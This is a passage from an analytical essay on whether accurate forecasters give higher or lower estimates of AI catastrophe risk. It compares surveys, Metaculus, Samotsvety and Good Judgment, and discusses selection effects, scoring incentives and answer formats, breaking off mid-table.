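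It would also have far more questions about AI than earlier datasets. The panel has reached its tenth wave, on AI's potential benefits (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). If ten waves eventually supply 50 scorable questions, and people's scores on different questions have an average correlation of 0.05, as assumed earlier for the XPT, the accuracy scores would have a reliability of 0.72. With a reliability of 0.7 for the risk estimates, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.21. Both the first and the eighth waves were completed by 264 experts and superforecasters, and a sample of that size would detect a correlation of 0.21 about 94% of the time.

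The separate estimates for slow and rapid progress are another advantage. Suppose Ruth gives rapid progress a 60% chance and Omar gives it 10%, and both expect slow progress otherwise. They agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. Ruth's overall estimate is 6.8% and Omar's is 2.8%, but they disagree only about speed. If progress turns out to be rapid, Omar should adopt the 10% he already gave for that case. An analyst who compared accuracy only with overall estimates could mistake Ruth's better forecast of AI progress for better judgement about its dangers. Comparing accuracy with the estimates for rapid progress alone would avoid this mistake.

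Many of LEAP's questions also concern adoption, and someone who expects AI to transform everything quickly can easily get these wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, since autonomous vehicles, for example, must deal with regulations city by city. A forecaster who expects rapid gains in capability but slow adoption could score well on both kinds of question, while someone who expects both to be fast would do well only on the capability questions.

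A few questions are more relevant to the arguments about catastrophe than benchmark questions are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the fourth wave covered AI's use in AI research because some experts believe this will cause an explosion in capabilities. The ninth wave covered harm that will be measurable soon. The median expert forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 will be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Someone who predicts such losses well has shown some understanding of how AI causes damage, though cybercrime is very different from mass death.

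Forecasts will be harder to score where no outside measurement exists. For some of these questions, the institute plans to ask panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date and use the panel's answer as the outcome. That seems reasonable for a quantity such as the share of work that uses AI. For questions closer to opinion, such as whether progress has been rapid, scoring this way would partly reward panelists for sharing the panel's majority view.

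### The Millennium Prize question

In LEAP's second wave, in August and September 2025, respondents estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. At the time, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. The superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts.

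Those who gave low forecasts often argued that the problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs, or pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. That is a rate of about 4% a year, which gives a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecasts were almost the same, at 10% and 20%. So in the short run, the typical expert expected AI to contribute to solutions about as often as mathematicians had previously solved the problems on their own.

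Those with high forecasts often cited AI's rapid improvement at mathematics and a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI, not DeepMind, published a computer-checked solution found by about 10,000 AI agents (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

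OpenAI's proof supports the people who gave high probabilities, but their scores depend on how the institute resolves the question. One panelist noted that AI's contribution must be something people probably could not have produced without it. A proof found by AI should meet that standard. The timing is less certain. Many panelists with low forecasts thought the prize rules made the earlier deadlines nearly impossible, because at least two years must pass between publication and an award. If the institute counts the solution itself, all three deadlines resolve as yes. If it waits for the prize, the 2027 deadline resolves as no, and the 2030 deadline could too, since the only previous award came more than seven years after publication.

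| Deadline | Median expert's forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the solution counts, the median expert scores well on the 2040 deadline and very badly on the 2027 one. Both scores reflect the same view, that AI would probably solve one of these problems but not soon, so averaging over the three deadlines would count one surprise three times.

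Forecasts for the 2040 deadline differ more between individuals than between the camps. If the event happens by then, someone who said 81% would have a Brier score of 0.04, and someone who said 30% would have 0.49. Even so, that outcome would favour the first person by only 2.7 to 1 (0.81/0.30), and, as with the XPT's AI benchmarks, an unskilled enthusiast who said 99% would score better than either. The outcome would also favour the less accurate members of the public, who tended to give this event higher probabilities.

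The institute does not appear to have announced a formal resolution or published any individual scores. It could still compare the catastrophe estimates of experts who said more than 81% with those of experts who said less than 30%, but the comparison would be very noisy. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, a true correlation of 0.30 between accuracy and risk estimates would appear as only 0.06 on a single question. Detecting a correlation that small 80% of the time would require more than 2,000 people, several times the number of experts and superforecasters on the panel.

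## Prediction platforms and forecasting teams with public records

The surveys and tournaments discussed so far scored people on a few dozen questions at most. Users of prediction platforms can answer hundreds, which makes their scores more reliable, and some of these users have also estimated the risk from AI.

### What Metaculus records about its users

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. When a question resolves, the site gives each forecaster a log score, the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. A forecast of 99% scores −0.01 if right and −4.6 if wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's Peer score as the average difference between their log score and other forecasters' scores on the same question, multiplied by 100. A leaderboard ranks forecasters by their average Peer score.

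Users choose their own questions, and choosing ones with weak competition improves their Peer score. Choosing easy questions doesn't, because everyone else finds them easy too. If Ruth forecasts questions that attract specialists and Omar forecasts questions that attract beginners, Omar can rank higher than Ruth with less skill.

The log score separates small probabilities better than the Brier score does, though still not well. If events have a true chance of 1%, it takes about 1,100 questions with the log score, or about 2,000 with the Brier score, to show clearly that someone who always says 0.1% is a worse forecaster than someone who always says 1%. Metaculus also doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions, so a user who thinks extinction is less likely than that cannot enter their actual estimate.

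In 2023, Metaculus staff counted 152 resolved questions about AI, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about quantities or dates. The questions covered capabilities, company funding, laws, export bans and hardware. On the yes-or-no questions, 2,052 users made 10,497 forecasts, or about five each including revisions, so most users had only a short record on AI even if they had a long one overall.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* examined 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Metaculus forecasts had been too low for benchmark scores but too high for computing power and the number of research papers. A forecaster who simply expected fast progress would therefore be less likely to score well on these questions than on the XPT's four AI outcomes.

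### The long-range catastrophe questions

Metaculus has hosted a set of questions about global catastrophes, the Ragnarök series, since October 2018. Users estimate the risk from AI in three steps:

| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, at some point before 2100? | 398 | 35% |
| If there is a global catastrophe, will AI be the cause? | 415 | 25% |
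| If AI causes a catastrophe, will the population fall by at least 95%? | 241 | 45% |

The first figure comes from *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), and the others come from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) and its 2019 continuation. The forecasts were recorded at different times, and the last one was 22% at another point. Multiplying the three steps gives a 3.9% chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100, or 1.9% with the 22% forecast. This outcome is much broader than extinction in the XPT. A 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people alive, while the XPT's threshold for extinction was 5,000.

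Splitting the risk into steps makes individual answers hard to interpret. Suppose Ruth gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and thinks there is an 80% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, while Omar says 50% and 20%. Omar's overall chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and Ruth's is only 4%, even though Ruth looks far more worried on the question about AI's share. An analyst would need both answers from each person, and many users may have given only one.

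About 1,800 people had answered jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), and their combined forecast was a 1% chance of extinction from any cause. That is compatible with a higher chance of near-extinction from AI, but the difference may also be partly because different people answered each question.

### Forecasts weighted by track record

Metaculus has published two combined forecasts, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and a record-weighted forecast that gives more weight to users with better records. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that the median forecasts for the whole Ragnarök series imply a 12.16% chance of a population fall of over 95% by 2100, while the record-weighted forecasts imply 3.66%. AI accounted for most of the record-weighted figure. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* puts AI's contribution at 3.39%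 in September 2023, up from 1.56% in June 2022.

The published figure based on the weighted forecast is lower than the other by a factor of 3.3. This could mean that users with better records are much less worried, but the whole gap could also come from "extremising", in which Metaculus moves the weighted forecast further from 50% because averages are too cautious. For example, multiplying log odds by 1.5 turns forecasts of 35%, 25% and 22% into 28%, 16% and 13%, which lowers their product from 1.9% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.2.

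The weights also reflect forecasters' skill across all subjects, and their benefit on AI questions is mixed. In the 2023 analysis by Metaculus staff, the weighted forecast did better than the median on yes-or-no AI questions, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207 (lower is better). It did slightly worse than the median on AI questions about quantities and dates, with an error score of 0.103 against 0.096.

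Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the catastrophe forecasts of individual users with strong and weak records on AI. The public API that Metaculus (2023) opened provides combined forecasts, which don't show how any one person answered different questions. However, according to niplav's *Iqisa*, which describes a software library for forecasting datasets, researchers can request the private data. With individual forecasts, they could calculate each user's Peer score on AI questions and correlate it with that user's catastrophe estimate.

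The study's chance of detecting a correlation would depend on how many people had answered enough questions of both kinds. With the reliabilities assumed for the AI Digest survey, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.15. The study would have a 43% chance of detecting it if 150 of the 415 users who forecast AI's share of the risk had also forecast ten resolved AI questions, and an 85% chance if all 415 had.

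### The missing payoff

A forecaster who correctly predicts extinction will never collect points. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is therefore to give extinction the lowest possible probability, since that forecast scores well if humanity survives and the score won't matter if it doesn't.

The joke describes a real flaw in the scoring. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p but states q, and values points after extinction at a fraction w of their value after survival. Their expected reward is

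wp ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p). The best stated odds are the honest odds multiplied by w. With w at 0.1, someone who believes 10% would say 1.1%. With w at zero, they would say the lowest number the site allows.

If all forecasters lowered their stated extinction estimates by the same factor, their ranking by estimate would not change. But a false link between accuracy and low estimates could arise if the people who care most about points both forecast more carefully and lower their estimates more.

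A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* argued that hardly anyone expects to benefit from Metaculus points awarded in 2100. The commenter estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that such a user would still care. The combined chance is about 1 in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the incentive to understate extinction risk. This seems right for 2100, but the incentive is stronger for questions about extinction within a few years. It is weaker for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, since most forecasters would survive to see their scores.

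A lack of effort may be the bigger problem. If points awarded in 2100 are worth almost nothing to users, they have little reason to spend hours on the question. Lifland, who later scored the AI Digest survey, guessed in 2022 that fewer than 20% of Metaculus' AI forecasters had put in as much work as it takes to read one long report on AI risk.

### Samotsvety's record and estimates

Lifland was writing for Samotsvety, a team that Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere founded on the forecasting platform INFER. They later invited people with strong records elsewhere to join. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first place among INFER's teams in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 the team's relative score was −3.259 (lower is better), compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for a group of professional forecasters.

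The members' individual records mostly cover general subjects, including contests about Covid, the 2020 US election and current events. Only one of the 16 profiles describes someone who forecasts mainly AI, and the page gives no separate scores for AI questions. These records therefore show general forecasting skill. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

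The team has published several estimates of harm from AI:

| Date | Outcome | People | Combined estimate | Individual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 11 | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| September 2022 | AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 11 | 38% | 4–98% |
| October 2024 | AI causes over a million deaths in one year within the next ten | 6 | 10% | 1–40% |

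To produce its estimates, Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest in log odds. The takeover estimate assumes that no other catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI exists. Before joining the team, five of the 11 forecasters had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority. Their combined estimates were lower, at 14% for takeover and 23% for existential catastrophe.

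The 2024 question covered much smaller disasters, since a million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity. The explanations in Samotsvety (2024) show how much the answers depended on judgement. One forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of a million deaths, including deaths in wars fought with AI, at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives an overall chance of 40% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). Another said their estimate oscillated between 0.2% and 20%.

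In 2022, one member of the team gave AI takeover a 3% chance and another gave it 91.5%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 350. Forecasters with strong general records can therefore hold very different views of AI risk. But we can't tell from these 11 people whether accuracy leads to higher or lower estimates. The team chose nearly all of its members for their accuracy, so there are no inaccurate members to compare them with, and it has not published each person's estimate beside their record.

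### Comparing Samotsvety with superforecasters

The team's 25% estimate is 66 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two are not directly comparable because a takeover that people survive would not count as extinction. The groups also overlap, because at least four of the 11 people in the 2022 survey are superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, provides a closer comparison. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a long report on AI risk, published the company's forecasts in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Samotsvety's corresponding figure is 38%, or 23% among the five members less involved in effective altruism. These estimates are still about four to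 six times as high as Good Judgment's, which may partly reflect different definitions, since Samotsvety counted any existential catastrophe caused by AI and set no end date.

Most of this gap comes from disagreement about what AGI would do, not when it will arrive. The Good Judgment superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070. Samotsvety gave it 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100, so its figure for 2070 should fall between those two, at most about 1.8 times the superforecasters' figure. Timing probably matters more in the comparison with the XPT, where the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 under almost the same definition as Samotsvety's.

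Good Judgment's superforecasters also estimated each step of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently advanced AI is possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building it misaligned | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
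| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps a 42% chance, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, about 50 times lower than Carlsmith's 25%. Overall, they gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and Carlsmith gave 5%. Forecasts of AI benchmarks mainly test views on the first step, where the superforecasters expected faster progress despite being less worried overall. Carlsmith also considered the last step largely a matter of ethics, which can't be resolved by looking at forecasting records.

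### Arguments for preferring one group

Lifland gave more weight to Samotsvety's estimate than to a superforecaster average, but admitted to bias. Most of the Samotsvety team had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and about five members had some expertise in AI. A superforecaster commenting on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because nobody pays them to study every question in depth.

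People who prefer the XPT's estimate point to its larger sample, 88 superforecasters against 11 Samotsvety members, and to the prizes it offered for predicting other people's answers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that Samotsvety engaged much more deeply with AI than the XPT superforecasters did, but that interest in AI influenced who joined the team.

Carlsmith found the superforecasters' written arguments mostly unconvincing and doubted their record on long-range questions. But higher risk estimates from them would have increased Carlsmith's worry, so Carlsmith reasoned that their lower estimates should reduce it at least somewhat.

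Neither side has shown that its preferred group forecasts AI better. Lifland cited a Covid question that superforecasters had got badly wrong. A commenter objected that anyone can find such misses in hindsight, and proposed comparing the groups on questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed, and said a tournament between Samotsvety and the superforecasters would be exciting.

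## Selection and topic engagement as explanations for the results

Samotsvety chose its members for their forecasting records, while almost anyone who followed a link could take the AI Digest survey. How people enter a sample can hide a relationship between accuracy and extinction estimates, or create one that doesn't exist among forecasters in general.

| Sample | How people entered | Likely effect |
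|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | High accuracy in earlier tournaments | Little variation in skill |
| XPT experts | Knowledge of a risk, and willingness to discuss it for months | More worried people than among experts in general |
| AI Digest survey | Volunteered through X, a newsletter or the organizers' networks | More people who follow AI closely or worry about it |
| LEAP experts | Standing in AI research, economics, industry or policy | Probably less selection on worry, though people can decline |
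| Metaculus catastrophe questions | Users chose which questions to answer | More people who are interested in catastrophes |
| Samotsvety | High accuracy, and often an interest in AI | Little variation in skill, and possibly more worry |

### Selection on accuracy

If everyone in a sample is about equally skilled, differences in skill can't explain much of their disagreement about extinction. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let ρ be the correlation between skill and extinction estimates among forecasters in general, and let u be the standard deviation of skill in the sample divided by the standard deviation in general. The correlation in the sample is then

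r = uρ / √(1 + ρ²(u² − 1)).

The formula assumes that a given difference in skill corresponds to the same difference in extinction estimates inside the sample as outside it. If superforecasters vary half as much in skill as other forecasters, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.15/√0.9325, or about 0.16. A study of 80 superforecasters would have a 28% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and it would need about 320 superforecasters to have an 80% chance.

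The halving is an assumption, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of XPT accuracy doesn't report the spread of skill within each camp. A hypothetical tournament might keep the top 2% of its entrants, whose skill follows a bell curve. If its scores measured skill perfectly, the spread of skill would fall to 33% of the original, and the correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.10. If the scores had a reliability of 0.5, some less skilled people would get in by luck, so the spread would fall only to 75% and the correlation would appear as 0.23.

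Selection should narrow the range of skill at forecasting AI even less, because earlier tournaments chose superforecasters mostly for accuracy on geopolitics. If the two skills correlate at 0.5, choosing the top 2% on the less reliable scores would leave 94% of the spread in AI skill and reduce the correlation of 0.30 to 0.28. Range restriction could therefore hide a link between general accuracy and extinction estimates, but it is a weaker explanation for finding no link between accuracy on AI and those estimates.

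Restriction also makes accuracy scores less reliable, because it shrinks the real differences between people but not the differences due to luck. A score with a reliability of 0.5 among forecasters in general would have a reliability of only 0.2 (0.25/1.25) in a group with half the spread in true skill. Together, restriction and unreliable scores would reduce the true correlation of 0.30 to an observed 0.07 among superforecasters, compared with 0.21 among forecasters in general.

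### Selection on concern

People who worry about AI have more reason to study it, answer surveys about it and join a tournament on extinction. The XPT's sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war as the subjects, so potential participants knew the topics when they volunteered.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to avoid this problem. They emailed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, describing the survey only vaguely and offering a $50 reward. Of the researchers they reached, 15% responded, and their checks found no response bias large enough to matter much.

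The two surveys asked very similar questions about the long-run impact of human-level AI. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the AI Digest survey, three quarters of respondents gave more than 10%. Selection on concern probably explains part of this gap. However, the AI Digest survey took place a year later, and the researchers had to divide 100% among several outcomes, which may have lowered their answers.

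An excess of worried people raises the median estimate in a sample, but it doesn't by itself link estimates to accuracy. A false link can arise if both accuracy and worry help people get in. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 20% are accurate and 20% are worried, with no connection between the two. People with either trait have a 50% chance of joining a survey, and people with neither have a 10% chance. On average, the survey then includes:

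| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 | 80 |
| Not accurate | 80 | 64 |

In the sample, 20% of the accurate people are worried, compared with 56% of the others. The correlation between accuracy and worry is −0.36, although it was zero among the original 1,000 people. This happens because someone who joined without being accurate probably joined because they were worried.

The XPT admitted superforecasters for their accuracy and experts for their knowledge of the risks. But the two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, so this selection effect can't have been large in the pooled results. It could be larger in the AI Digest survey, which may have attracted both keen forecasters and people worried about AI, but didn't record why each person joined.

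Selection also affects which forecasters people hear about. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results looked at the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for strong performance over two years. Samotsvety, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter, whose own estimate was also relatively high, warned that the sample was tiny and "very confounded by community effects".

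### Who joined the XPT and who stayed

According to the XPT's full report, the organizers contacted existential risk organizations, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They chose 80 experts from hundreds of applicants, 32 of them for expertise in AI. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

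The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (about 42% and 9%, respectively), according to the same report, as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Members of this community may have adopted one another's estimates, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached their estimates independently.

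The 33-point difference in meetup attendance between the AI experts and the superforecasters is probably too small to explain the gap in their extinction estimates. The AI experts' median estimate, expressed as odds, is about eight times the superforecasters'. For attendance to account for all of that, going to a meetup would have to multiply a person's estimated odds of extinction by more than 500. Even if every AI expert had attended one, the factor would have to be about ten. In Samotsvety's 2022 survey, the whole group's estimated odds of an AI takeover were only about twice those of the members less involved in effective altruism.

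Dropout may have changed the expert group further. Another commenter under the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is a more unusual choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the commenter suspected that the remaining experts were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments for extinction. To test this, the commenter proposed giving participants personality questionnaires and recruiting a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects.

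Even a large difference in dropout between worried and unworried experts would have a limited effect on the group's makeup. If half of the experts were worried at the start, and 40% of the worried and 62% of the unworried dropped out, overall dropout would be 51%. Worried experts would then make up 61% of those who remained.

There is also some evidence against this explanation. Karger told Rodriguez that the AI experts' median extinction estimate fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% by the end. If many unworried experts had left, the median should have risen, unless the remaining experts lowered their estimates. The institute could check more directly by comparing the first-stage estimates of those who left and those who stayed.

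Participants mentioned effort more than beliefs when describing their experience. In a comment under the announcement, one participant said they kept going because they had made a commitment, wanted more forecasting in the world and hoped for the prize money. Another lost motivation because everything took longer than expected. One forecast about pandemics took them around 90 minutes, and feedback often took more than a week to arrive. If people like this stayed but stopped trying, their later forecasts may be a poor measure of their ability.

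The expert label also didn't guarantee knowledge of machine learning, so the camps are a poor measure of how much each person knew about AI. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey met only some of the participants but noticed none with substantial machine learning expertise, and felt as knowledgeable about AI risk as the experts.

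### Engagement with AI

Time spent following AI could link accuracy to extinction estimates even among people of equal forecasting ability. Someone who follows the field knows the latest benchmark results, which should improve their short-term forecasts, and has probably read more arguments that AI could cause extinction. If hours of engagement correlate at 0.4 with both accuracy on AI and extinction estimates, and nothing else connects the two, accuracy and extinction estimates will correlate at 0.16.

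Grace and colleagues report that researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. But this doesn't show that thinking about the risk increases worry, since people who are already worried may choose to think about it more.

The follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk suggests that further study alone does little to change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it over eight weeks and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said it was because governments and ordinary people had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

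However, these participants already held strong opposing views, and someone meeting the arguments for the first time might change their mind more. The organizers also found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism. The hours spent on the project partly reflect personality as well. The sceptics took longer over each question and met more deadlines, so the institute suggests they may have been more conscientious.

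McCluskey thought a lack of engagement did matter in the XPT. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand the case against that view. But after the follow-up project, Karger told Rodriguez there was no evidence that the participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the topic.

### Whether to control for engagement

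An analyst can control for engagement by comparing only people who have spent about the same time on AI. Whether this is a good idea depends on why engaged people forecast better and worry more.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are equally talented forecasters. Ruth studies AI for 300 hours, learns how quickly it is improving, predicts the benchmarks well and puts the risk of extinction at 5%. Omar studies it for ten hours, predicts the benchmarks badly and puts the risk at 0.5%. Controlling for engagement would remove this difference from the analysis. But most people become accurate about a subject by learning about it, so Ruth's knowledge is a good reason to give her estimate more weight.

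But perhaps Ruth already put the risk of extinction at 5% and studied AI because she was worried. Studying AI then improved her benchmark forecasts but didn't change her extinction estimate. In that case her accuracy isn't evidence for her estimate, though it would look like evidence if we didn't control for engagement.

Controlling for engagement can also make accurate forecasters appear to give lower estimates of extinction risk, even if accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated in the whole group. Some people spend many hours on AI because they worry about it, and others because they are good at it and a company employs them to work on it. Among people who spend the same number of hours, the less worried ones will then tend to be more talented, and so to forecast more accurately.

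Hours are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. If recorded hours had a reliability of 0.5, controlling for them would only reduce the correlation in the earlier example from 0.16 to about 0.09, when the correct value is zero. An analyst might mistake the remaining correlation for an effect of forecasting ability.

It therefore makes sense to report results both with and without the control. The uncontrolled result is more useful to someone choosing whose estimates to adopt, provided that forecasters weren't already worried before they studied AI. The controlled result comes closer to showing whether forecasting ability is linked to extinction estimates among people with equal knowledge. To separate the explanations better, researchers could ask people new to the subject for extinction estimates, pay a random half of them to study AI for 40 hours, and then compare the two groups' benchmark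 forecasts and new extinction estimates.

### High and low numbers for every hazard

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants' estimates of AI, nuclear and biological risks were highly correlated, though its announcement gives no coefficients. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain these correlations, since it is of little use in estimating the risk of nuclear war.

Domain experts' median extinction estimates exceeded superforecasters' by a similar factor for nuclear war and AI, even though the nuclear experts and AI experts were mostly different people. For nuclear war, a comment under the announcement gives medians of 0.55% among domain experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a ratio of about seven. For AI, the ratio is about eight. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI, partly because both experts and superforecasters gave AI larger probabilities.

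People could generally tend to give high or low numbers for several reasons. Karger suggested to Rodriguez that participants may disagree about how fragile the world is, or about how well regulators respond to danger. People may also agree about the risk but use small probabilities differently, so that one person writes 1% where another who is equally worried writes 0.01%.

Comparing each person's AI estimate with their other estimates gives a better idea of how much they worry about AI in particular. Suppose Ruth puts the risk of extinction at 5% from AI and 1% from nuclear war, and Omar puts them at 0.5% and 0.01%. Ruth's estimate for AI is ten times Omar's, but she thinks AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while he thinks it is 50 times as likely.

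This general tendency can hide a link between accuracy and worry about AI. If the tendency is unrelated to accuracy and accounts for half the variation in AI extinction estimates, and the other half correlates with accuracy at 0.30, the full estimates will correlate with accuracy at only 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21.

The link between forecasting skill and AI risk estimates could also have a cause unrelated to AI. The XPT participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every hazard, so their low AI estimates may reflect a general tendency to give low probabilities or a belief that civilization is resilient. Their skill at predicting others would then be weak evidence about the specific arguments for AI risk.

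Subtracting the general tendency can also remove a justified part of people's AI estimates. If the world is fragile, people who recognize this are right to give higher estimates for AI too. Estimates of biological risk also partly include risk from AI, since AI might help someone design a pathogen. Asteroids and volcanoes would make a better comparison, because AI hardly affects them and scientists know roughly how often they have caused mass extinctions.

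### Examples and answer formats

Karger described to Rodriguez the experiment that produced the drop of six orders of magnitude in the public's extinction estimates. When respondents gave percentages, their median estimate was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause, by factors of 600,000 and 750,000.

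The examples included a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Taken literally, the typical answer meant that AI was less likely to cause human extinction than a random newborn was to become president. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

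Because the researchers changed the format and added examples at the same time, the experiment doesn't show which had the larger effect. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that odds make people think of lotteries and percentages make them think of elections, while another thought that the rare examples mattered more. Testing percentages and odds, each with common and with rare examples, would separate the two effects.

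Examples can also raise estimates and make them more accurate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual chance is about 1 in 50,000. But one case doesn't show that examples help on average, and nobody knows the true chance of extinction.

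AI researchers may be less sensitive to wording, though the evidence is limited. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned them different questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% for any such outcome caused by AI advances and 10% for only those caused by humans' inability to control AI, even though the narrower risk can't be larger than the broader one. The medians differ by only a factor of two, but neither question used odds or a list of examples.

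The answer format could easily determine whether more accurate forecasters appear to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. Less accurate people may be more easily swayed by the numbers on the page, so they might give higher estimates than accurate people when answering in percentages and lower ones after seeing examples of rare events.

Pooling the public with XPT participants can produce a correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates that doesn't exist within either group. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant on accuracy. Suppose the groups are the same size, and within each group accuracy has a standard deviation of 1, extinction estimates have a standard deviation of 1.75 in base-10 log odds, and the two are unrelated. If the typical extinction estimate is 1% among participants and 2% among the public, the pooled correlation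 is −0.06. If the public's typical estimate is instead 1 in 30 million, the correlation is +0.57.

The +0.57 figure illustrates how misleading a comparison can be when one group responds much more strongly to examples than another, or when researchers combine surveys that used different formats. It is not a prediction, because the participants' answers might also change in the new format. An analyst should compare people who answered the same question in the same format, and check whether their ranking stays similar in another format.

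### A regression to separate the explanations

A regression can estimate how AI extinction estimates vary with accuracy among people who are similar in other ways. A suitable model is

L = b₀ + b₁A + b₂C + b₃H + b₄N + b₅D + error.

L is a person's estimate of AI extinction risk in base-10 log odds. A is their standardized score on resolved AI questions, where higher is better. C is 1 for experts and 0 for superforecasters. H is the logarithm of the hours they had spent on AI before forecasting, because the difference between 10 and 100 hours probably matters more than the difference between 1,000 and 1,090. N is their average estimate of extinction risk from hazards other than AI, also in log odds, and D is the date of their forecasts.

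| Term | What it removes from the comparison |
|---|---|
| AI score (A) | Nothing, since its coefficient is the result of interest |
| Camp (C) | Average differences between experts and superforecasters, including those caused by recruitment |
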